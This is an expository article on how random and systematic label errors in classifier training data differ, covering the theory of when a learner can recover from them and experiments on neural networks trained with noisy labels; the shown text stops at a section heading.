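# Systematic and random label errors in training data, and why standard data cleaning misses the systematic ones

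## What makes a label error random or systematic?

In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from a training set of examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat" or "dog". The algorithm uses these examples to build a classifier, a model that assigns labels to new inputs. Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the simplest theory assumes the labels are correct, which is rarely true in practice.

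A label error is a recorded label that differs from the true label of the input under stated criteria, such as "cat" recorded for a photo of a dog. The technical literature calls these errors label noise, and calls the share of labels that are wrong the noise rate. Estimates of the noise rate vary widely. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites roughly 5% for real-world datasets, while *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a range from 8.0% to 38.5%.

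Label errors are random when they are scattered across the training set with no pattern, and systematic when they are concentrated on inputs that share a feature. A model can learn systematic errors as if they were part of the task. The noise rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds because it measures only the share of labels that are wrong.

### Definitions

A label error is random if nobody could predict it from the input and the input's true class. A labeller who mislabels one photograph in twenty, whatever the photograph shows, makes random errors.

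When errors are class-dependent, the true class affects which wrong label is likely. Song and colleagues give the example of labellers confusing a dog with a cat more readily than with a fish. Within each class, the errors are still random, so every dog is equally likely to be mislabelled.

A systematic error recurs for inputs that share some feature, so that a learner can predict it from the input.

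The same definitions can be written in symbols, with *x* for the input, *y* for its true label and *ỹ* for the recorded label. Whether label errors are random or systematic depends on how much of *y* and *x* affects P(*ỹ* | *y*, *x*), the probability of a recorded label given the true label and the input.

| Kind of error | Probability that true label *i* becomes recorded label *j* | Names in the literature |
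|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | One error rate for every class and every input | Symmetric noise; "noisy completely at random" |
| Random within the class (class-dependent) | *T*ᵢⱼ, the same for every input *x* | Asymmetric or class-conditional noise; "noisy at random" |
| Systematic | *T*ᵢⱼ(*x*), which changes with the input *x* | Instance-dependent or feature-dependent noise; "noisy not at random" |

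The "at random" names come from Frénay and Verleysen's 2014 survey, *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*. They describe the uniform case with a biased coin that decides whether the label will be wrong and, if so, a fair die that picks one of the wrong labels. Class-dependent errors require a transition matrix of probabilities *T*ᵢⱼ, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label, where each row sums to 1. Systematic errors require, in principle, a separate matrix for every input.

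*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes class-dependent noise as a special case of input-dependent noise in which all inputs have the same matrix, and uniform noise as a special case of class-dependent noise. Medical statisticians make only one distinction among these types. They call errors that depend on the features "differential" and all others "nondifferential". This distinction is also the most important one for what follows.

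The word "systematic" has no agreed meaning. MIT's lecture *Label Errors* (2024), by the developers of confident learning (a widely used method for finding wrong labels), puts class-dependent noise under the heading "Systematic/Asymmetric" and lists input-dependent noise separately. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) likewise traces class-dependent noise to "systematic confusion between classes". This usage makes some sense, since a tendency to call dogs cats is a kind of regularity, but it applies one word to two patterns with very different consequences. From here on, "systematic" refers only to errors that a learner can predict from the input, and class-dependent errors count as random.

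### White dogs

In his deep learning course, Andrew Ng warns students about a labeller who consistently marks white dogs as cats. Suppose a training set has photographs of 50,000 dogs and 50,000 cats, and 10% of the dogs are white.

In case A, labellers mark each dog "cat" with probability 0.1, whatever its colour. In case B, they mark every white dog "cat" and no other dogs. In both cases, they label every cat correctly.

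| Photographs | Number | Labelled "cat" in case A | Labelled "cat" in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 5,000 | about 500 | 5,000 |
| Other dogs | 45,000 | about 4,500 | 0 |
| Cats | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Case B contains 5,000 wrong labels, and Case A contains about 5,000. The count in Case A depends on chance, with a standard deviation of 67, so it will almost always be between 4,800 and 5,200. The noise rate is therefore 5% overall and 10% among dogs in both cases. Both cases also have the same transition matrix, in which the row for dogs is 0.9 "dog" and 0.1 "cat", and the row for cats is 0 "dog" and 1 "cat".

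The entry of 0.1 in case B is an average over all dogs. No single dog has a 10% risk of being mislabeled; a tenth of them are certain to get the wrong label and the rest are certain not to, so the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. This average doesn't show where the errors are. Frénay and Verleysen warn that the overall error probability can be almost zero while errors cluster densely in certain regions of the input space, and they suggest looking at the error probability for a given input and class instead. For a white dog, that probability is 0.1 in case A and 1 in case B, so a learner trained on case B has strong evidence that white dogs are cats.

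(Strictly, case A is class-dependent and not uniform, because only dogs suffer. Theorists call this one-sided noise. It is still random in the sense that matters, since nothing about a dog's photograph indicates whether its label is wrong.)

Neither the noise rate nor the matrix separates the two cases, but trying to predict the recorded labels does, as the definition of a systematic error suggests. Suppose someone trains a classifier on half of the photographs and compares its predictions with the recorded labels of the other half. In case A, no classifier can be expected to match more than 95% of those labels, because it cannot predict which tenth of the dogs got the wrong label. In case B, a classifier that has learned the colour rule can match all of them.

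Chen and colleagues turned this reasoning into a statistical test. If errors depend only on the true class, then the best possible guess for each class is its most common recorded label. The expected disagreement with held-out labels is thus at least

1 − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ maxⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of class *i* in the data. (For the dogs and cats of case A: 1 − (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05.) They applied the test to Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs in 14 classes with many wrong labels. A subset with corrected labels supplied the estimates of the class shares and the matrix, and these put the minimum disagreement at 38.17%. A network trained on 500,000 of the photographs disagreed with the recorded labels of the rest only 16.05% of the time. So it must have learned to predict a good part of the errors from the pictures.

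They put the probability of such a result under class-dependent noise below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. That exponent should not be taken too seriously, because the calculation accounts only for sampling variation in the held-out photographs and treats the estimated matrix as exact. Still, the matrix would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

Frénay and Kabán (2014) wrote in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* that nobody yet knew if and when each of the three patterns was the most realistic. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) states that in practice the chance of a wrong label often depends on the input.

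The lecturers at MIT defend the simpler assumption of class-dependent noise, in which the chance of each kind of label error depends only on the true class. They point out that in real image collections, people labelled many boars as pigs but no missiles or keyboards as pigs. This shows that the class matters, but not that every boar is equally likely to be mislabelled. A boar in a farmyard is presumably more likely to be labelled a pig than a boar in a forest. Their practical argument seems stronger. Without some assumption about the errors, one cannot tell a wrong label from a wrong prediction, and modelling how errors depend on the input takes many assumptions about the data. One can model class-dependent noise with a single table of numbers.

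### Where the errors come from

Random errors come from events unrelated to the content of the input. Frénay and Verleysen mention accidental clicks by users reporting spam, and data entry mistakes, which by one estimate affect around 5% of database fields when nobody takes special care. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) adds momentary inattention and fatigue.

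A systematic error has a cause that depends on the input or on something correlated with it. One such cause is an unclear category boundary. If no written rule distinguishes a letter from a memo, similar documents repeatedly get the same wrong label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports this pattern in a large collection of scanned pages. A shared misconception has the same effect, as with Ng's labeller, who faithfully applies a wrong rule.

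Software applies rules even more consistently than people do. Many projects have no budget for labelling by hand, so they use keyword rules or pseudo-labels, which are labels that an earlier model gives to new data. Diochnos notes that the earlier model may be biased on some parts of the data and label them wrongly more than half the time.

Label errors are slightly harder to classify as random or systematic when a program extracts the labels from text. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the labels come from radiologists' written reports, and according to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, ambiguities in those reports cause errors that are hard to quantify. If a parser misreads a particular phrase, it will mislabel every report with that phrase. But the classifier's input is the X-ray, not the report, so the errors are systematic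 for the classifier only if the phrase is associated with something visible in the X-ray. For example, radiologists might use the phrase for faint shadows, or one hospital might favour it and have a scanner that leaves a mark on the film.

Proxy outcomes, which are easy to measure and stand in for the thing of interest, raise a similar question. Frénay and Verleysen describe medical studies in which patients get a biopsy but healthy controls get a cheaper, less accurate test, because a biopsy would be too invasive. Wrong labels then concentrate among the controls, which Frénay and Verleysen classify as class-dependent noise. But if the cheaper test mostly misses small tumours, the errors also depend on tumour size, and a classifier trained on scans can learn that pattern.

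A single, consistent cause can produce either random or systematic errors. Suppose a labeller confuses two keys and swaps "cat" and "dog" for a whole morning. If the photographs reached him in shuffled order, the errors are random, because nothing in a photograph indicates whether he labelled it that morning. The same confusion would produce systematic errors if that morning's photographs all came from one dog show with green carpet in every picture, because the wrong labels would then be associated with the carpet.

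### Honest disagreement and deliberate poisoning

All of this assumes that a true label exists. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts questions such as "Does this image contain a bird?", on which people largely agree, with questions such as "Is this comment toxic?", on which careful people differ. She calls the spread of plausible answers human label variation and keeps the word "error" for mistakes such as attention slips. She also avoids "disagreement", because it implies that the differing views cannot all hold.

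This is why the definition of a label error refers to stated criteria. If the instructions for a toxicity task specify that insults between friends do not count as toxic, a labeller who marks one as toxic has made an error. If the instructions don't cover such insults, two labellers can give opposite answers without either being wrong.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human judgements about language models' answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases, so treating all the disagreement as noise would mostly delete legitimate opinions.

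Telling random errors from systematic ones takes extra work. VariErr NLI is a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and its makers asked labellers to explain their choices. In a second round, described in *EVADE* (2025), judges assessed whether each explanation supported the label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalysed this dataset and found that the differences came less from hard items than from stable tendencies of individual labellers, and from the match between particular labellers and the judges who reviewed them. A consistent pattern in someone's labels is not necessarily an error, since a labeller can hold a defensible reading of "follows from" and apply it every time. The second round is also not a neutral check if its results depend partly on who reviews whom.

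Deliberate poisoning is also a separate matter. Diochnos distinguishes it from noise because a poisoner chooses which examples to alter and can alter only up to a fixed number of them, whereas noise arises while the data are being generated, in places nobody selected. A saboteur who relabelled every white dog would produce the same training set as case B. A model would learn the same thing from it, and nobody could tell from the labels alone that the errors were deliberate.

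### A matter of degree

Few real training sets look like case A or case B. Suppose that a little over half of the labellers believe white dogs are cats, and that everyone also mislabels one dog in twenty by accident. White dogs then get the label "cat" with probability 0.55 and other dogs with probability 0.05, which gives 2,750 wrong labels on white dogs and 2,250 on the others. The total is again 5,000, and the noise rate and transition matrix are the same as before.

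If *w* is the error rate among white dogs and *o* is the rate among the others, every pair with 0.1*w* + 0.9*o* = 0.1 yields the same matrix. The difference *w* − *o* roughly measures how systematic the errors are: it is 0 in case A, 0.5 in the mixed case and 1 in case B. In the mixed case, learning that a dog is white raises the estimated chance of a wrong label from 10% to 55%.

Hard inputs often produce a mixture of systematic and random error. Frénay and Verleysen cite evidence that people labelled the more difficult items of one text dataset more or less at random. One could predict that the errors would be concentrated among the difficult items, but not which of those items would be mislabelled.

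Theorists have also studied a restricted version called Massart noise, in which the error rate can vary between inputs but must stay below one half for every input. The dogs would meet that condition with *w* at 0.4 and *o* at about 0.067, and most white dogs would still be labeled "dog". With *w* at 0.55, most white dogs are labeled "cat".

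## Why can a learner recover from random errors but not from systematic ones?

When errors are random, the correct label is usually still the most common one for each kind of input, so a learner with enough data can find it. Systematic errors can make a wrong label the most common one for some kinds of input. A learner that fits the data well will then give the wrong answer for those inputs, and more data of the same kind will not help.

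### Unlimited data

Take two classes, with cats as class 0 and dogs as class 1. The argument needs four quantities:

- η(*x*) is the probability that the true label of input *x* is 1. For a clear photograph of a dog it is 1, and for a blurry one it might be 0.6.
- η̃(*x*) is the probability that the recorded label of *x* is 1.
- ρ₀ is the probability that a true 0 becomes a recorded 1.
- ρ₁ is the probability that a true 1 becomes a recorded 0.

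A recorded 1 can arise in two ways. Either the true label is 1 and the labeller got it right, which has probability (1 − ρ₁)η(*x*), or the true label is 0 and the labeller got it wrong, which has probability ρ₀(1 − η(*x*)). Adding the two gives

η̃(*x*) = (1 − ρ₁)η(*x*) + ρ₀(1 − η(*x*)) = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)η(*x*) + ρ₀.

If errors are random, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the same for every input, so this is the equation of a straight line. When ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, the line slopes upwards, so random errors compress the probabilities into the range from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₁ but keep them in the same order. If ρ₀ + ρ₁ equals 1, the line is flat and the recorded label carries no information about the true one.

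A learner with unlimited data can work out η̃(*x*) for every input, and it picks class 1 wherever η̃(*x*) is above ½. Suppose both classes have the same error rate ρ. Subtracting ½ from both sides of the equation gives

η̃(*x*) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(*x*) − ½).

So if ρ is below ½, η̃(*x*) is on the same side of ½ as η(*x*), and the learner gives the same answers it would have given with correct labels. It doesn't need the value of ρ, or even any indication that the data contain errors.

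Unequal error rates change the value of η(*x*) at which the learner switches from "cat" to "dog". η̃(*x*) now crosses ½ where η(*x*) = (½ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). In case A, where ρ₀ is 0 and ρ₁ is 0.1, this is 0.56, so the learner would answer "cat" for a blurry photograph with a 52% chance of showing a dog. The learner still classifies clear photographs correctly if both rates are below ½.

A learner can recover from class-dependent noise even when one of the error rates exceeds ½. Diochnos gives the usual condition as ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1. If labellers marked 60% of dogs as cats and no cats as dogs, η̃ would be 0.4 for clear dogs and 0 for clear cats, so a cut-off of 0.2 instead of ½ would separate them. The learner has to know the error rates to choose that cut-off. Im and Grigas (2023) note in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that many methods estimate the rates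 from anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. At an anchor point for dogs, η̃ is 1 − ρ₁, and at one for cats it is ρ₀.

The calculation is similar for *K* classes if labellers err at rate ρ and spread their errors evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong labels. For each class *k*,

η̃ₖ(*x*) = (1 − ρ*K*/(*K* − 1)) ηₖ(*x*) + ρ/(*K* − 1).

The slope is positive if ρ is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. With ten classes, a learner can therefore tolerate a noise rate of almost 90%. At a noise rate of 80%, for example, the correct label still appears 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong ones only 8.9% of the time. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) checked the limit by training a small network on images of handwritten digits with evenly spread errors. The network's accuracy held up until the noise rate approached 90% and then collapsed.

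### The price of random errors

Real learners have limited data, and random errors make them need more of it. Consider a classifier with a true error rate of *R*. It disagrees with a recorded label if the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or if the classifier is right and the label is wrong. With the same error rate ρ for both classes, the probability of disagreement is

(1 − ρ)*R* + ρ(1 − *R*) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*R*.

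Suppose one classifier has a true error rate of 5% and another has 10%. At a noise rate of 40%, they disagree with 41% and 42% of the recorded labels, respectively. The better classifier still has the lower measured error, but the gap has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 1. Chance fluctuations in a measured error rate shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many examples. For a noise rate ρ, this factor is 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 1.6 at 10% noise, 6.25 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

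Angluin and Laird turned this into a theorem in 1988, and Diochnos sets out the proof. Let *H* be the set of classifiers that the learner chooses from, and |*H*| their number. To get a true error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

2 ln(2|*H*|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

examples and to pick the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. The theorem assumes that *H* is finite and contains the correct classifier, that each label flips independently with the same probability, and that the learner knows some upper limit on ρ below ½, which then takes the place of ρ in the formula. For infinite sets, a measure of their complexity replaces ln|*H*|.

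(The theorem counts examples and ignores computing time. Parity functions, which depend on whether an even or odd number of certain input bits are 1, are learnable from clean labels. Nobody has found an efficient way to learn them under random noise, and several cryptographic constructions rely on the problem being hard.)

Diochnos also presents a less obvious result, due to Sloan. Suppose a coin toss selects each example with probability ρ, and an adversary decides whether to flip the labels of the selected examples. The same number of examples is still enough. Each time the adversary leaves a label alone, the correct classifier gains one agreement and no other classifier can gain more than one, so the correct classifier keeps its lead. The learner is protected because the adversary can't choose which examples are selected.

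### When the error rate depends on the input

When errors are systematic, ρ₀ and ρ₁ depend on the input, so we write them as ρ₀(*x*) and ρ₁(*x*). The equation for η̃(*x*) still holds at each input, but the line it describes can differ between inputs, so an input with a higher η(*x*) can have a lower η̃(*x*). For example, a clear photograph of a white dog has η(*x*) = 1, so η̃(*x*) = 1 − ρ₁(*x*). If more than half of white dogs are labeled "cat", η̃(*x*) is below ½, and the classifier that best fits the data labels the photograph "cat".

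More data makes that answer more likely. Suppose labellers call a white dog "cat" with probability 0.55. Among 11 white dogs, "cat" will be the majority label about 63% of the time, so a learner with little data has a fair chance of getting the right answer by luck. With 101 white dogs the figure is 84%, and with 1,001 it is about 99.9%. If the probability were 0.45, the same three percentages would apply to "dog".

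With unlimited data, a learner can still find the correct label for a clear input if systematic errors affect fewer than half of that input's labels. It can also find the more likely class for an ambiguous input if both classes have the same error rate at that input and the rate is below ½, because the equation with 1 − 2ρ then applies to each input separately. So a learner can sometimes recover from predictable errors. They do damage when they are concentrated enough to outnumber the correct labels for some inputs.

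Concentrated errors can mislead a learner even when they are few. In an example from Diochnos, a saboteur chooses which labels to flip, and the learner must give a single answer for each region of the input space. The saboteur can make the learner wrong on regions that contain a share ε of all inputs by flipping only slightly more than ε/2 of the labels. White dogs make up 5,000 of the photographs in the running example, or 5%, so 2,501 wrong labels would make "cat" their majority label. Labellers make about twice as many errors in case A, yet a learner with enough data still gets every photograph right.

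### A perfect learner on the white dogs

Suppose a learner has unlimited data from the same labellers and always picks the most probable recorded label. It is tested on 100,000 new photographs, in the same proportions as before, whose labels contain the same kind of errors. The table also includes the mixed case from earlier, with error rates of 0.55 for white dogs and 0.05 for other dogs.

| | Case A | Mixed case | Case B |
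|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's answer for white dogs | Dog | Cat | Cat |
| Learner's answer for other dogs | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Learner's answer for cats | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| True accuracy | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Score against the recorded test labels | 95% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Score of a classifier that is always right | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In case A, the learner is right about every photograph but loses 5 points because 5% of the test labels are wrong. In case B, it is wrong about every white dog but gets a perfect score. A classifier that is always right would score 5 points lower than the learner in case B and half a point lower in the mixed case, so a developer who compared models by test score would prefer the learner.

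The test score would also give a misleading estimate of the noise rate in case B. With uniform random errors and unlimited data, the correct classifier disagrees with exactly a share ρ of the labels, and no classifier can disagree with fewer. The lowest achievable disagreement therefore estimates the noise rate, and Diochnos describes a procedure that uses it to find a safe upper limit on ρ. This also works in case A, but in case B the lowest achievable disagreement is zero, which would suggest that the labels are clean.

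Knowing the transition matrix doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the learner knows the matrix that cases A and B share. Under class-dependent noise, it could recover the true probabilities by solving the equation for η:

η(*x*) = (η̃(*x*) − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

In case B, η̃ is 0 for white dogs, so the corrected probability is also 0 and the answer is still "cat". For other dogs, η̃ is 1 and the corrected probability is 1.11, which is impossible. This shows that the errors are not spread evenly over the dogs, as Chen and colleagues showed for the clothing photographs in Clothing1M. But it doesn't show which animals labeled "cat" are really dogs.

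### Two explanations for the same labels

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would always produce different data. If two values would produce the same data, no method can tell them apart from the data alone, however much there is.

In case B, someone who sees only the photographs and recorded labels could explain them in two ways. The white animals may be dogs that the labellers got wrong, or they may be an unusual breed of white cat that looks very much like a dog, in which case all the labels are correct. Both explanations imply the same photographs with the same labels in the same proportions. People reject the cat explanation because they already know what dogs look like, but a learner that starts with only these data has no such knowledge. A small number of trusted labels for white dogs would rule out the cat explanation.

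Even with unlimited data, a learner can determine only one number for each input, η̃(*x*), but the equation has three unknowns there: η(*x*), ρ₀(*x*) and ρ₁(*x*). Under class-dependent noise, all inputs share the same two error rates, so a learner can measure them at a couple of anchor points and use them everywhere. When the rates vary with the input, the learner can't infer them elsewhere from an anchor point. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) points out that, for *K* classes, the learner would have to estimate *K*² functions of the input instead of *K*² constants. An input such as an image can have thousands of dimensions or more.

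Im and Grigas used this ambiguity to prove a limit on what any learner can achieve. Their construction has three possible inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*. Input *a* is always positive and *c* is always negative, so both classes have an anchor point. Input *b* is ambiguous, and the two versions of the problem differ only there. With one choice of numbers, they look like this:

| | True share of positives at *b* | Labelling errors at *b* | Recorded share of positives at *b* |
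|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive version | 2/3 | A quarter of positives become negative | 1/2 |
| Mostly negative version | 1/3 | A quarter of negatives become positive | 1/2 |

The recorded labels at *b* are evenly split in both versions. A learner that answers "positive" there is right in two thirds of cases in the mostly positive version but only one third in the mostly negative version. Answering "negative" has the opposite result. Both error rates are well below ½, so even mild errors can hide the right answer if the input is ambiguous and the errors mostly go in one direction.

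The resulting theorem is a minimax lower bound, meaning it describes how well the best possible learner does on its worst problem. Let ρ now be an upper limit on ρ₀(*x*) + ρ₁(*x*) at every input. For any learner and any number of examples, there is a problem on which the learner's expected error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at least ρ/16. In the example above, ρ is 0.5, so the bound is about 3 percentage points.

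The theorem assumes two classes and a ρ below 1. (Im and Grigas call ρ the average noise rate in their abstract, but the theorem uses it as an upper limit.) It also assumes that both classes have anchor points and that the number of nearly ambiguous inputs is limited. Under class-dependent noise, a learner could find the best classifier with these assumptions, so the harm the bound measures comes from letting the rates vary between inputs. Case B breaks the assumption that ρ is below 1, because a white dog is always labeled "cat". *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* doesn't cover case B either, because its theory similarly requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 at every input.

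Im and Grigas also proved an upper bound for ordinary training, which fits the recorded labels as if they were correct. Compared with training on correct labels, it adds at most 3ρ to the error rate, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the data grow. This assumes that measured error rates converge to the true ones across all the classifiers under consideration. Both bounds are proportional to ρ, and from this Im and Grigas conclude that ordinary training is optimal and that more sophisticated methods are unnecessary without further assumptions. But the upper bound is 48 times the lower one. At ρ = 0.1, the lower bound on the unavoidable loss is 0.6 points and the upper bound on the loss from ordinary training is 30 points, so the bounds don't rule out a much better method.

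### When is it best to ignore the errors?

Zhu and colleagues reached a sharper version of the same conclusion by measuring how much information the recorded labels carry at each input. For two classes, their measure, called relative signal strength, is

*M*(*x*) = (η̃(*x*) − ½)/(η(*x*) − ½),

or zero if the ratio is negative. It compares how decisively the recorded labels favour one class with how decisively the true labels do. For *K* classes, one compares the lead of the most probable class over each other class and takes the smallest ratio. *M*(*x*) is zero wherever the most probable recorded label differs from the most probable true label.

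In case A, *M* is 0.8 for every dog and 1 for every cat. In case B, it is 0 for white dogs and 1 for everything else. Under uniform random errors, *M* is 1 − 2ρ for every input.

Now suppose that *M*(*x*) is greater than some number κ for all but a share ε of the inputs. With *n* examples, Zhu and colleagues proved that ordinary training exceeds the best achievable error rate by at most

ε + a term proportional to (1/κ)√(*V*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors,

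where *V* measures the complexity of the set of classifiers. As *n* grows, the second term disappears and ε remains. Setting κ to 1 − 2ρ recovers the earlier price of random errors: to keep the second term at the same size, *n* has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

They also proved that no learner can guarantee a loss below ε(*K* − 1)/*K*, plus a similar term that shrinks with *n*. With *K* = 2 and ε = 0.05, as in case B, the first term is 2.5%. The perfect learner loses 5% because it doesn't know where the bad labels are. A learner that knew it couldn't trust the labels of white animals, but had no other information about them, could guess those labels at random and be right half the time.

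The upper bound requires independent examples and a set of classifiers that includes the best one for the recorded labels. It also requires the learner to find the classifier that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks trained directly on noisy labels often overfit them.

Ignoring the errors costs nothing in the long run if the most probable recorded label is correct everywhere. Zhu and colleagues found exact conditions for this:

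- If the true class of every input is certain, the correct label has to be more probable than each wrong label, for every input and every class. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern.
- If inputs can be ambiguous to any degree, the errors also have to be spread evenly over the wrong labels, at a rate below (*K* − 1)/*K* that is the same for all classes. The rate can still vary from input to input.

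Case A meets the first condition if all the photographs are clear. Case B fails both.

The paper's title, *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, is therefore easy to misread. Ordinary training is nearly optimal in case B only because every other method lacks the same information, and it still gets all the white dogs wrong.

Zhu and colleagues roughly estimated ε for CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs labeled by human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40.21% of the labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the correct labels and another on the noisy ones, then compared the two to see where the most probable label changed. They conjecture that it changed for no more than 4% of the inputs. If so, a learner can recover from most of the human errors in this collection. The estimate may be too low, though, because a simple classifier can miss small clusters of inputs with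 consistently wrong labels.

### Adding assumptions

Methods that claim to handle input-dependent errors need another source for the missing information. *MIND* (2026), for example, describes each input's transition matrix as a weighted mixture of a few basic matrices and assumes a form of anchor points in the features a network learns. If real errors don't have this structure, its guarantee doesn't apply.

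Berthon and colleagues instead give each label a confidence score, which is the probability that the label is correct. Their method also needs anchor points, and they assume that when a label is wrong, the choice of wrong class doesn't depend on the input. They suggest that when a model did the labelling, its output probabilities can serve as the scores. This would fail in case B if the model had learned that white dogs are cats, because the correct score for those labels is 0 and the model would output a score close to 1.

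The method in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) relies on the model being right often enough to begin with. It removes suspect examples during training, and the paper proves that it will keep a correctly labelled example if the model gives the true label a probability above 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. In the mixed case, 2,250 white dogs have the correct label. A model that fits the recorded labels gives "dog" a probability of 0.45 for each of them, which is below ½, so the guarantee doesn't cover the examples that could have corrected the model.

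## What happens when neural networks are trained on each kind of error?

In experiments, neural networks largely behave as the theory predicts. They tolerate a lot of random error, but they learn errors that follow a pattern. Unlike the perfect learner, they also fit random errors if trained for long enough, because they have enough parameters to memorise individual training examples.

### Simulated annotators

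An early demonstration came from computational linguistics, where researchers judged labelled data by how well the annotators agreed. A common measure, Cohen's κ, is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Many researchers trusted data with κ above 0.8 and tolerated values down to 0.67. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested this rule on simulated data with known true labels.

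The experiment used 3,000 generated examples, each with one of five labels and a single feature that could take five values. The labels were corrupted to imitate a fallible annotator, and a neural network was trained on 2,000 of the examples. It was then tested on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. This was repeated for 200 versions of the corrupted labels, with κ from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label.

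When the annotator made random mistakes, the network's true accuracy was higher than its accuracy measured against the corrupted labels, as in case A. When the annotator overused the least common label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low κ its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. If the feature predicted the label very strongly, this overestimate occurred only when κ was below about 0.55. It occurred at values of κ that researchers tolerated when the relationship was moderate or strong, and could occur even above 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

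The strength of the relationship matters because it determines how far the most probable true label leads the others. Suppose that, for some value of the feature, this label has a probability of 30% and the overused label has a probability of 17.5%. An annotator who changes 12% of all other labels to the overused one makes the overused label the most common. If the probabilities were 60% and 10%, the annotator would have to change more than a third of the other labels. These errors are class-dependent, and they mislead the network just as the errors in case A mislead a learner about blurry photographs.

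Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether the two sets of labels are correlated. A correlation indicates a pattern, but its absence doesn't rule one out.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a similar simulation for statistical inference. Three simulated annotators recorded adverse events in a drug trial, and a regression on each annotator's labels estimated the drug's effect, whose true value was 1.0. One annotator made random errors, and its labels gave an estimate of 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall, but one undercounted events in the treatment group, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other undercounted them in the control group, which gave 1.43.

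### A hundred random labels for every correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how much random label error image classifiers can tolerate. They kept a set of correctly labelled images and added images with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised 91% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

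With ten digits, a random label is correct a tenth of the time. So of every 101 labels for a digit, about 11 were correct and about 10 were for each of the nine wrong digits. The correct label was only slightly more common than each wrong one, but the network still learned it.

Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the random labels towards particular wrong classes. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) later proved in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* that, with unlimited data, a network starts to make mistakes at exactly this point.

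The networks needed more data when more of the labels were random. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. In theory, with α random labels per correct one, the relative signal strength is 1/(1 + α), so the total number of examples has to grow in proportion to (1 + α)². Only one example in 1 + α is guaranteed to be correct, so the number of those grows in proportion to 1 + α. Going from ten random labels to fifty should therefore multiply that number by 51/11, or about 4.6, which is close to the factor of 5 in the experiment.

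The paper's title claims more than its experiments support. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels but kept all the correct ones, whereas errors in an ordinary dataset replace correct labels. They found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones. More importantly, none of their errors depended on anything about the image other than its class.

### One noise rate, two structures

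*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) held the noise rate fixed and changed only how the wrong labels were chosen. On CIFAR-10, it compared random wrong labels with a rule that always changed a corrupted label to the next class in the list. In the condition with the most errors, which the paper calls 100:100, accuracy was 85.35% with random labels and 40.72% with the rule. If 100:100 means one corrupted label for every correct one, the wrong label was as common as the right one under the rule, and a network could do little better than guess between them.

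*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) also describes errors that favour one wrong class as harder than uniform ones, and attributes this to the wrong labels being visually plausible. But Rolnick and colleagues found that skewing labels towards easily confused classes did slightly less harm than skewing them towards random classes, which suggests a different reason. The correct label's lead over the most common wrong label probably matters more. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, that lead is about 56 percentage points if the errors are uniform, but only 20 points if they all go to one class.

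Both of these structures are class-dependent. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* offers a way to run such comparisons with systematic errors. It generates the errors by corrupting the images in known ways, so an experimenter knows which feature caused an error.

### Why networks fit random errors late

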